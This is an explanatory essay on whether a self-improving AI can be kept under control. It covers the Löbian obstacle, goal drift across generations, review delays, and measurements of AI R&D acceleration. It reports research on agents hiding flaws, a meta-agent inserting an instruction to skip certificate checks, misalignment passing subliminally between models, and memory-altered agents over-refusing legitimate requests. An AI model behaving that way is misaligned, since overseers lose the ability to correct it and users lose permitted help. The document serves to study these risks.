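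Such reasoning can start from how a system works. According to *Vingean reflection*, a reference article on the Alignment Forum, the programmers of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had good grounds to believe that it was trying to win because they knew how it searched through possible continuations. In formal work, the AI may reason about a successor's actions only in general statements, such as "every action that the successor takes will be safe", and not from a list of the specific actions it will take.

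*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one version of a system as trusting another if it would not want to modify the other version when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if each version trusts later versions to keep it, so that the properties repeat over time like the pattern on a tiled floor. The paper applies the same definition of trust to people and AI, so that people can trust an AI if they would have no reason to wish its decisions were different.

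Deep Blue's programmers wrote its search procedure themselves. The builder of a modern AI knows the training method but not exactly what the training has produced, and the same is true of an AI that trains its successor. That AI might be much better than people at reading the successor's internal workings. People would then have to rely on its report, so they would need to trust the AI before they could trust the successor.

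### The Löbian obstacle

A cautious AI might require proof before building a successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) and ran into a problem in mathematical logic.

Take an agent that acts only after proving that the action is safe. It reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic and for reasoning about programs and proofs. Now it considers building a smarter successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Approval looks like a formality, but the agent needs a proof, and the obvious one goes like this:

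1. The agent has to prove that every action b the successor takes is safe. It can't check the actions one by one, because it can't predict them.
2. It knows the successor's rule, so it can prove that if the successor takes b, then T proves "b is safe".
3. To conclude that b really is safe, it needs a general principle: for every b, if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
4. The agent would have to prove this principle in T, which is impossible if T is consistent and some actions are not provably safe.

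Step 4 follows from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let □φ stand for "T proves φ". By the theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. So T can prove that "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ.

To see why, suppose T proved □φ → φ but did not prove φ. Then adding "not φ" to T's axioms would not cause a contradiction. The enlarged theory, T*, would prove both "not φ" and □φ → φ, so it would prove that T does not prove φ. That is equivalent to T* being free of contradictions, so T* would prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent theory of this kind, so T must have proved φ.

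If T proved the general principle for every action, then by Löb's theorem T would prove every action safe, including the release of a lethal virus, and the agent could not use T to check safety.

The agent could reason in a stronger theory, T₁, which is T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. This axiom lets it approve a successor that reasons in T, but that successor has the original problem again and can approve only a successor with a still weaker theory. If the makers add a hundred such axioms, the first agent reasons in T₁₀₀, its successor in T₉₉, and so on. Each generation can prove less than the one before, even though it is supposed to be smarter, and the hundredth successor is back to plain T and can't approve another agent like itself.

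This does not mean that the successors are dangerous. T may be sound, and mathematicians rely on the axioms of arithmetic without having proved their soundness from those same axioms. The obstacle applies to an agent that accepts only proofs in its own theory and approves successors by this general route. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the loss of strength, but they thought these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. They also left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions under uncertainty.

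One practical solution is for people to vouch for the theory by installing a proof checker that the AI can't change. The AI may then modify itself only if it supplies a proof that the checker accepts. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that programs which inspect and rewrite themselves should attach proofs to their modifications, and argues that progress in verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting. But because the checker is fixed, the AI could never improve the standard for accepting its changes. People would also have to state formally what the proofs should establish, and "safe for humanity" is much harder to formalize than "never reads memory it doesn't own".

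Another approach is to reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch some positive results for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means doing whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. An agent that chooses its whole plan of behavior at once gains nothing by rewriting itself, because the plan could already include any behavior a rewrite would produce. The proof assumes that an agent's rewards depend on what it does, not on how its code is written. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one computation never has to trust a later self.

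A more realistic agent decides one situation at a time, and it can get stuck with a worse outcome than it could have had. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then presses again, knowing that this is its second try. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other try, it will press red on this one too. It would earn more if it always pressed green, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. To prove that such an agent would not rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it never gets stuck in this way, an assumption they call unjustifiable.

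The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Most people building self-improving software today don't ask for proofs. The coding agents that Wang and colleagues studied, for example, edit their own code and keep versions that do well on benchmarks. Löb's theorem is no obstacle to these agents, but each time they accept a new version, they may be making a mistake.

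### How small errors add up

Goals handed down from version to version face the same arithmetic as repeated rounds of oversight. If each generation has a 99 percent chance of passing on the goals its makers care about, errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance that the goals survive 100 generations is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To have a 99 percent chance of surviving all 100, the goals need a chance q of surviving each one, where

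q¹⁰⁰ = 0.99, so q ≈ 0.9999.

Nobody knows how many generations there would be between the first self-improving AI and a superintelligence. If there were ten, and each had a 1 percent chance of failing to pass on its goals, the original goals would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving, which is bad but not hopeless. The failure rate has to be about 1 in 10,000 per generation, a hundred times lower.

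A check between generations can greatly improve these odds. In the table, the failure rate is still 1 percent unless noted otherwise, and the builder replaces any successor that fails the check.

| What happens between generations | Chance that the goals survive 100 generations |
|---|---|
| No check | 37% |
| A check catches 60% of failures | 67% |
| A check catches 99% of failures | 99% |
| The same check, but a tenth of failures fall in a blind spot it shares with the builder | 90% |
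| No check, but the failure rate halves with each generation | 98% |

Catching 99 percent of failures is hard. Pu and colleagues tested TeSearch, a method for finding compact sets of software tests, on a coding agent. The selected tests rejected 59.9 percent of the revisions that changed the agent's behavior, while the tests already in its code repository rejected 25.3 percent. TeSearch also raised false alarms on 4 percent of the revisions that did not change the agent's behavior. These were ordinary changes to a fairly simple program, and a subtle change in a superintelligence's goals would presumably be harder to catch.

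Overseers might also repair a bad version after it is running. If a good version goes bad 1 percent of the time, and people restore a bad one half of the time in each generation, then in the long run about 98 percent of versions will be good. This works for faults that leave people able to intervene. But repair doesn't change the 37 percent chance of getting through 100 generations without a bad version, so it does little to address Yampolskiy's fear that one failure could be final. A capable system with the wrong goals would also have a reason to prevent the repair.

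Errors in different generations may not be independent, and dependence can lower or raise the overall risk. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the method of building successors has a hidden flaw that ruins every generation, and nothing else can go wrong. Each generation still has a 1 percent chance of failing, but the chance that all 100 succeed is 99 percent, compared with 37 percent if failures were independent. Long chains are much less worrying if most of the risk lies in getting the method right at the start.

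A check catches fewer failures when the checker makes the same mistakes as the builder. An AI that reviews its own successor is likely to overlook whatever it overlooked while designing it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which one model wrote problems and another solved them, each training on the other's output, and the two increasingly agreed on wrong answers. If all failures fell in such a shared blind spot, the check would catch none of them and the chance would drop back to 37 percent.

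The failure rate might also change from one generation to the next. Yampolskiy worries that it would rise. Errors that don't harm a system's performance are hard to detect, so they could accumulate over generations, like mutations, until the system malfunctions or begins to misjudge its own successors. People who favor bootstrapping hope the rate would fall, because each generation of trusted AI should be better at checking the next. If the rate halves each time, the length of the chain is almost irrelevant, as the last row of the table shows, because the first few generations carry nearly all the risk. People are also best able to inspect those early generations.

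Developers can also limit the total risk of wrong decisions in advance. Pu and colleagues mention the Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical tests and divides the permitted risk among the updates. A total risk of 1 percent, spread evenly over 100 updates, allows each update the 1 in 10,000 chance of error calculated above. The guarantee depends on the quality of the tests, and no test yet measures whether an update preserves a system's goals.

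### Drift and inheritance in present systems

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure drift directly. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, 189 tasks, split equally between programming, grade-school mathematics and questions that test truthfulness. The model answered, received an assessment of its answer, and tried again, for up to 20 cycles per task. After each cycle, a "Goal Drift Index" compared the new answer with the first one in meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical distribution. The process stopped if the index rose above a threshold, set at 0.44 in the main results.

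Quality rose by 18.3 percent in programming, 16.8 percent in mathematics and 3.8 percent in truthfulness. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. The model broke none of the explicit rules in programming or mathematics, but it broke rules 170 times in the truthfulness tasks, and 91 of these violations were fabrications. Drift trended flat or downward on 121 tasks and upward on 68.

These figures are weak evidence about whether goals survive self-improvement. The loop prompts the model for a better answer, so it revises answers and not the way the model learns. The index also measures how much an answer has changed, and correcting a wrong answer may change it a lot. Sahoo and colleagues expect more drift in a loop without their safeguards, but they report no such run. They also give inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that settled down before the limit, 27.5 percent in one place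 and 91.5 percent in another. They acknowledge that the index can't reveal a problem that was there from the start, and that human oversight may stop working on very capable or deceptive systems.

Other experiments made lasting changes to a model or agent. Qi and colleagues (2024), whose work Pu and colleagues summarize, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B on harmless examples for a single pass and then tested them with 330 harmful requests. Both models complied more often after the training, although nothing in the new data encouraged it. Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the memories of a web-browsing agent, keeping its parameters fixed. The agent became more likely to act unsafely when given memories of carrying out harmless tasks. Memories of refusing requests made it safer but also caused it to refuse too many legitimate ones.

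Safeguards can drift as well. Pu and colleagues describe a study in which an AI system's skills evolved together with the program that graded them. When the researchers removed the fixed reference points for grading, almost everything began to pass one measure of report quality, so the system would have appeared to be doing extremely well to anyone watching only that measure.

The experiment closest to the hardest case used Hyperagents, a system in which a "meta-agent" rewrites both the agent that does the tasks and its own procedure for making improvements. Pu and colleagues report that Roesner and Kohno (2026) planted tasks in the system's benchmark that involved self-signed security certificates, which ordinary software rejects because no independent party has vouched for them. The meta-agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited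 the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks. They kept doing so after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark, because nothing in that benchmark penalized the flaw.

That flaw was an instruction that a person could read, but Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. A misaligned teacher passed on misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

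Gong and colleagues list this as one way unsafe tendencies could reach successors, and they also cite studies in which hidden behaviors survived later safety training. The effect matters for self-improvement because a developer who lets one model write training data for the next can't rely on reading the data to find out what the next model will learn from it. But the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, so a successor built on a new design might not inherit traits in this way. Nothing in the mechanism favors bad traits, so a well-aligned model might also pass on its good ones.

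All these loops are short or shallow compared with the hardest case. Among the systems that Pu and colleagues tabulate, one coding agent edited itself 15 times, another system went through two cycles of training, and Hyperagents ran for 100 rounds of search. These numbers can't be compared with one another, let alone with generations of a superintelligence. Researchers who study systems that revise their own improvement procedure have mostly measured gains in ability and seldom checked whether safety rules survived. The systems also had little understanding of what they were changing. A superintelligence that wanted to keep its goals would probably notice an instruction to skip certificate checks, and could remove it. If it wanted something its makers did not, it could also hide a flaw much better than the meta-agent did.

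## How fast could self-improvement go, and what would speed do to oversight?

Nobody knows how fast self-improvement could go. If AI did all the work of AI research, present estimates allow that progress might speed up until software doubled in power every few days, or might slow down as ideas became harder to find. Speed matters for control because people need time to review, test and correct a system, and they don't get faster when the AI does. Anthropic's models already seem to be improving about twice as fast as they used to, probably in large part because of AI, although people still choose the problems and judge the results.

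### Reviews that finish too late

Even a perfect safety test would be of limited use if it took longer than building the next version, because that version would have replaced the tested one before overseers got the results.

Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's online summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were measuring the pace of research, not the safety of a model, and a thorough safety review of a superintelligence might take much longer.

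Suppose that a safety review takes R = 11 weeks and that a generation takes G weeks to build. A developer who waits for each review before starting on the next version needs G + R weeks per generation instead of G. Waiting therefore slows the developer down by a factor of

1 + R/G.

| Time to build a generation | Later generations finished before the review ends, if the developer doesn't wait | Slowdown if the developer waits |
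|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 0 | 1.4 times |
| 11 weeks | 1 | 2 times |
| 4 weeks | 2 | 3.75 times |
| 1 week | 11 | 12 times |
| 1 day | 77 | 78 times |

The faster self-improvement goes, the further careful developers fall behind those who skip safety reviews. Suppose a developer spends eleven weeks reviewing each generation of a system before starting the next. The reviews reduce its speed by less than a third if a generation takes half a year to build, but if a generation takes a week, the developer moves at one-twelfth the speed of a competitor who skips them.

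Adding reviewers would not remove the delay. Eleven teams working in parallel could give every weekly version a full review, but by the time each review finished, the version's eleventh descendant would already be running. If the version had a flaw that its successors inherited, such as the instruction to skip certificate checks in the Hyperagents experiment, people would have to undo eleven generations of work. AI reviewers could shorten the delay, but people would then need to trust them. Some checks, such as watching how a system behaves over months of real use, take a long time however capable the reviewer is.

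The number of generations matters less if each one changes little. A review of this week's version may still largely apply to next week's if only a few settings differ. Overseers therefore need to know how much more capable the software becomes while they are reviewing it.

### Will each doubling come sooner than the last?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy example to explain the main forces that would be at work if AI took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. At first the chips can run only one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

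Suppose the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs eighteen. Two researchers take three months to write six papers, and four researchers take four and a half months to write eighteen. The workforce keeps doubling, but the work triples each time, so progress slows down. Now suppose that each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, and each later one takes 75 percent as long as the one before. The times add up to

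2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 8 months.

In the toy example, the software becomes infinitely efficient after eight months. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so some limit would have to stop the process earlier. Progress is steady if the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, matching the growth of the workforce.

Economists use a more general version of this model. Let S be the level of the software, measured by how much research AI can do on a fixed stock of chips, and let E be the total research effort. The growth rate of S, in percent per month, is proportional to

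E^λ × S^(−β).

The exponent λ is the return on research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. The exponent β stands for how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, effort rises in step with the software, so E is proportional to S and the growth rate is proportional to

S^(λ − β).

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, this gives

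λ = 1.2: 2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87

λ = 0.8: 2^(0.2) ≈ 1.15.

The next table shows what this means if the first doubling takes 30 days, a starting pace that Forethought also uses for illustration.

| Doubling | Days needed if λ = 1.2 | Days needed if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 30 |
| 2nd | 26 | 34 |
| 3rd | 23 | 40 |
| 6th | 15 | 60 |
| 11th | 7.5 | 120 |

If λ is 1.2, software power in the model becomes infinite after about 232 days. If λ is 0.8, progress slows from the start, but the software still doubles seven times in the first eleven months, becoming 128 times as powerful. An eleven-week review would take longer than any of those doublings. Overseers could therefore fall behind even without an intelligence explosion, because their ability to keep up depends at first on the starting pace of progress, not on whether it is accelerating.

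### Estimates of the returns

The ratio r = λ/β is how many times software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Growth speeds up if r is above 1. Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the number of people working on it grew.

Forethought collected several such estimates, most of them by the research group Epoch AI. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for related fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Across algorithms in general, efficiency on large problems improved by about 28 percent a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent, which suggests an r of about 4.

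These figures mostly measure how much less computing power software needs to do things it could already do. Forethought thinks that counting new abilities might double r, and that counting improvements made after a model's main training might double it again. But past researchers had growing amounts of computing power, and a fixed supply of chips could make discoveries much harder. Forethought's best guess is an r of about 1 to 4 under past conditions and about 0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware.

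That last range includes both a slowdown and an explosion. Forethought ignores losses from researchers duplicating one another's work, which amounts to setting λ to 1. If r were 3 and the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r were 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in just under a year and then much more slowly. Forethought considers an explosion fairly likely if AI takes over the research and nobody intervenes, but is not confident of it.

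*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that also lie on both sides of 1. It argues that the data behind such estimates have serious problems, because researchers can't measure software effort or the resulting progress well. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a more elaborate forecast, complained that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies. A better model can't make up for such inputs. Because r is so uncertain, overseers have no good reason to plan only for the slow case.

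These estimates describe a world where AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked what it would take for progress to keep accelerating before then, without any growth in staff or computing power. In simplified form, their condition is

r × a × b > 1,

where a is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1 percent more capable, and b is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when its software becomes 1 percent more efficient. In Forethought's scenario a × b is 1, because doubling the software doubles the workforce. If people and chips still limit research so much that a × b is only one half, r has to be above 2.

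Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether AI progress is accelerating itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. For acceleration to be self-sustaining, each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, though this figure comes from unreliable reports of how much faster AI makes engineers. They conclude that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but that the effect has been growing and might cross the threshold soon.

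Their analysis also corrects Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Even if machines could design better machines with no people involved, each improvement might be so much harder than the last that progress would slow.

### Chips, experiments and training runs

A company can run more copies of an AI researcher as its software becomes more efficient, but the copies also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If a million AI researchers have to share the same chips, their extra ideas may add little to progress. How far clever thinking can replace experiments is perhaps the most important unknown in the debate. One attempt to measure this from AI companies' behavior was inconclusive.

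Forethought gives several reasons why progress might continue on fixed hardware. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can stand in for large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AIs doing the research, with plenty of time to think, could also catch mistakes before running an experiment and stop it once they had learned enough. But many past discoveries may have depended on growing computing power, because each new scale made some easy discoveries possible for the first time. With fixed hardware, there would be no new scales to explore.

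Training a leading model may also take months of continuous computation, and a generation that depends on such a run must take at least that long. Overseers could review one version while the next was training. Forethought expects developers to shorten the runs once speed becomes valuable enough. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of 10 to make the model better. Some improvements don't need a long training run. The coding agents studied by Wang and colleagues improved by editing the software around a model, and a system that improved mainly in this way could produce new generations very quickly.

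AI may also speed up some parts of research and not others. Suppose that a training run has two stages that each use 50 units of computing, and that AI learns to make only the second stage more efficient. Even if that stage eventually needs no computing, the run still uses 50 units, so efficiency has only doubled. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the remaining part. Overseers could not tell from the early months of a spurt whether an explosion had begun.

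In reality, the number of chips can grow. Better AI brings in more money, which its developers can spend on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger loop to work more slowly than improvements in software, since somebody has to make the chips and supply the electricity.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives unusually detailed figures on the company's own use of AI. The table lists the main figures, with reasons to treat them with caution.

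| Measure | Earlier | Later | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | A few percent, before February 2025 | More than 80%, May 2026 | Engineers still directed and reviewed the work |
| Code merged per engineer per day | The 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 | It counts lines, whatever they are worth |
| Length of software task a model could complete, in human working time | 4 minutes, March 2024 | 12 hours, about two years later | The model succeeds only half the time at that length |
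| Speedup of code that trains a small AI model | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | It depends on how slow the original code was |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training code run four times as fast, so on this task Claude went from below human level to far above it in a year. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speedup of real training runs. People also set the goal and the measure of success in advance, which makes the task much easier to automate than research in general.

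Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated the difference. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives an increase in each researcher's output of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times.

Research also depends on computing power. Under one proposed rule for combining the two, the overall pace of research rises by

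2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8 times.

The true figure could be lower if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or if engineers now ask for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. It could be higher if AI also helps with planning and analysis. Kwa's central guess is that AI multiplies a researcher's output by about 2.5.

Researchers' own estimates don't settle how much AI speeds up their work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company considers somewhat too high. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a previous Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its size and the way it framed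 its questions. METR (2026) reported in February that controlled experiments have become harder to run because many programmers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who refuse probably include many of the people AI helps most, so the experiments are likely to understate its effect.

In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR looked instead at how fast the models themselves were improving. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear specifications. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell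 to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace and would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought something other than AI's help probably contributed in late 2025. A new kind of model can speed up progress without doing any research itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

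Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which anyone would need to estimate r. METR could at least disclose that it had relied on evidence the public can't see. It also took no payment from Anthropic. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

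The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR, working from the private version, calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review was published on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15. If each new generation of models took a month, that judgment would have come more than three generations late.

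Progress could stay at twice the old rate for years without becoming an explosion. In the growth model, it would keep accelerating only if each gain made the next one come sooner. But according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Further acceleration may also become harder to notice. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure as they grew.

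### What people still do

People at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on, set the goals, and decide how to measure success, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. They direct the AI that writes the code and review what it produces, although Claude now also checks every proposed change. In METR's assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting it might do so soon.

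Researchers often call the missing ability "taste", meaning a sense of which experiments are worth running. Anthropic tested something close to it by asking Claude what to do next at 129 points where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's choice in 51 percent of cases. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64 percent. The comparison favors the AI because the researchers had chosen badly in all of these cases. Where the researcher's choice had been good, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

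Managing a whole project takes more than choosing the next step. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a summer 2026 study in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind new, unpublished conference papers and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed at the research. They stuck with approaches that had clearly failed and did not respond properly to feedback. Anthropic's test could not have revealed this weakness, because it covered only the choice of a single next step, at moments the company had picked in advance.

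### Where the trend may lead

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress levels off because good judgment doesn't come from more data and computing, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since none of the trends it measures has started to level off. In the second, AI does most of the work while people still set the direction and judge the results. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this one. In the third, AI designs its own successors, the supply of computing power determines how fast progress goes, and people mostly oversee and verify the work. Anthropic worries that the occasional misalignment of present models could worsen with each generation, but also thinks well-aligned models might solve the problem or decide to stop.

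The future in which people stay in charge may not be stable. Suppose people do a tenth of the work of AI research and AI makes the other nine tenths ten times as fast. By a rule known as Amdahl's law, research as a whole speeds up by

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10) ≈ 5.3 times.

The people's share of the time has risen from a tenth to more than half. Even if AI did its part of the work instantly, research could go no more than ten times as fast as before. A company that wants to go faster will try to remove its slow steps, such as human code review at Anthropic, but those steps are where people find out what the AI is doing. An automated reviewer may replace some of them well. Anthropic calculated that having Claude review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, but missed the rest.

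Salvaggio doubts that such a system could run without people, and asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. An AI company's system consists of models, training methods, graders and people, and someone has to decide what counts as an improvement. Models have improved most in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. This doesn't show that models can judge progress in the parts of research that no program can grade. Many copies of one model may also tend toward the same ideas, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until only noise is left.

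This is a good reason to doubt that skill at coding will carry over to all of AI research. It also fits the experiment in which two models that trained on each other's output came to agree on wrong answers. But a loop of several models, each grading or training the others, would be just as hard to oversee as a single model improving itself if nobody could keep up with it. A loop with poor judgment could still be fast or harmful, since it might improve quickly at whatever its graders reward.

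Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect AI to transform society, but don't assume that automating research will lead to superintelligence. They think how quickly AI's effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They therefore put much of their hope in making institutions more resilient.

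They may well be right that hospitals, courts and most companies will take years to reorganize themselves around AI. That delay would give society time to adapt to existing AI systems, but it would help overseers less inside an AI company, where the developer can use a new model to help develop the next one without waiting for anyone outside to adopt it.

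## Has control of such a system been proved impossible?

Control of such a system has not been proved impossible. Yampolskiy and others have proved that some demands cannot be met, such as obeying every conceivable order or testing every possible program for safety. But people could keep a superintelligence safely under control without fully meeting any of them. The proofs also concern certainty, so they don't rule out making the risk very low.

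Yampolskiy tries to prove that none of his four kinds of control can guarantee both safety and control. He begins with the two extremes, explicit and delegated control.

### The order "Disobey!"

Under explicit control, a machine carries out its orders almost literally. Yampolskiy imagines giving such a machine the order "Disobey!" He concludes that the machine is uncontrolled either way, because if it obeys, it is disobeying an order, and if it disobeys, it is also not doing what it was told. He modeled the argument on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and Gödel's incompleteness proof. He distinguishes the order from one that is simply impossible to carry out, such as "draw a four-sided triangle".

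An ordinary order divides a machine's possible actions into a set O, the actions that count as obeying, and the rest. For "stop the car", O contains every action that stops the car. For "draw a four-sided triangle", O is empty because no such drawing is possible. "Disobey!" requires O to contain exactly the actions that are not in O. No set can do that, so a passenger who says "Disobey!" has not told the car to do anything.

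The paradox proves that no machine can obey every order a person might utter. But it has little to do with superintelligence, since a soldier can't obey "Disobey!" either, and that doesn't put an army out of control. A car given the order could ask the passenger what they meant, and it would still stop when told to stop. Control depends on whether people get the outcomes they coherently ask for and can stop the machine when they change their minds, and the paradox doesn't threaten either of these.

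Real orders conflict in more ordinary ways. One passenger may want to turn left and another right, or a single passenger may ask the car both to drive carefully and to arrive in ten minutes. The car can ask which order to follow, but a system that makes thousands of decisions a second can't ask about each one, so its makers have to give it some discretion.

Malicious orders are a more serious problem. Yampolskiy argues that an AI is dangerous if malicious people can control it, and that if they can't, everyone else has lost control of it too. The second claim doesn't follow. A car that refused to drive into a crowd but obeyed every other order would still be mostly under its owner's control. Drawing up a list of forbidden orders for a superintelligence would be much harder, but nobody has proved that it can't be done.

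### Handing over the decisions

Under delegated control the AI makes the decisions, so people lack control almost by definition. Yampolskiy also has to show that they would not be safe. His example is Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a superintelligence does what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were.

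Yampolskiy writes H₀ for humanity as it is and Hₙ for the improved humanity whose wishes the AI would carry out, where n is very large. The values of Hₙ might be very different from those of anyone alive. He expects the AI would have to force these values on people or replace those people with others who already held them. Hₙ might even adopt antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence, and let humanity die out.

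He also argues more generally that a superintelligent adviser with the same values as the people it advised would not be very useful to them, and that one with different values would leave them neither in control nor safe. But an adviser can share people's values and still be useful because it knows more. A doctor and a patient may both want only the patient's recovery, but the patient still needs the doctor to choose the right drug.

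The argument about Hₙ is stronger, because nobody knows where the extrapolation would lead and people might be horrified by the result. This is a good reason to reject the proposal, or to let people veto the AI's decisions, but it doesn't show that every form of delegation is unsafe. Yampolskiy accepts that losing control to an AI would not necessarily endanger humanity's existence.

People can also delegate for a limited time, as a patient does who has no say under anesthetic for two hours and then regains it. Taking back control from a superintelligence might be much harder, even if it did not resist. Yampolskiy quotes a warning from Ted Kaczynski's anti-technology manifesto that people might become so dependent on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. That could well happen, but it is a forecast of human behavior, and better planning might prevent it.

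### The space between the extremes

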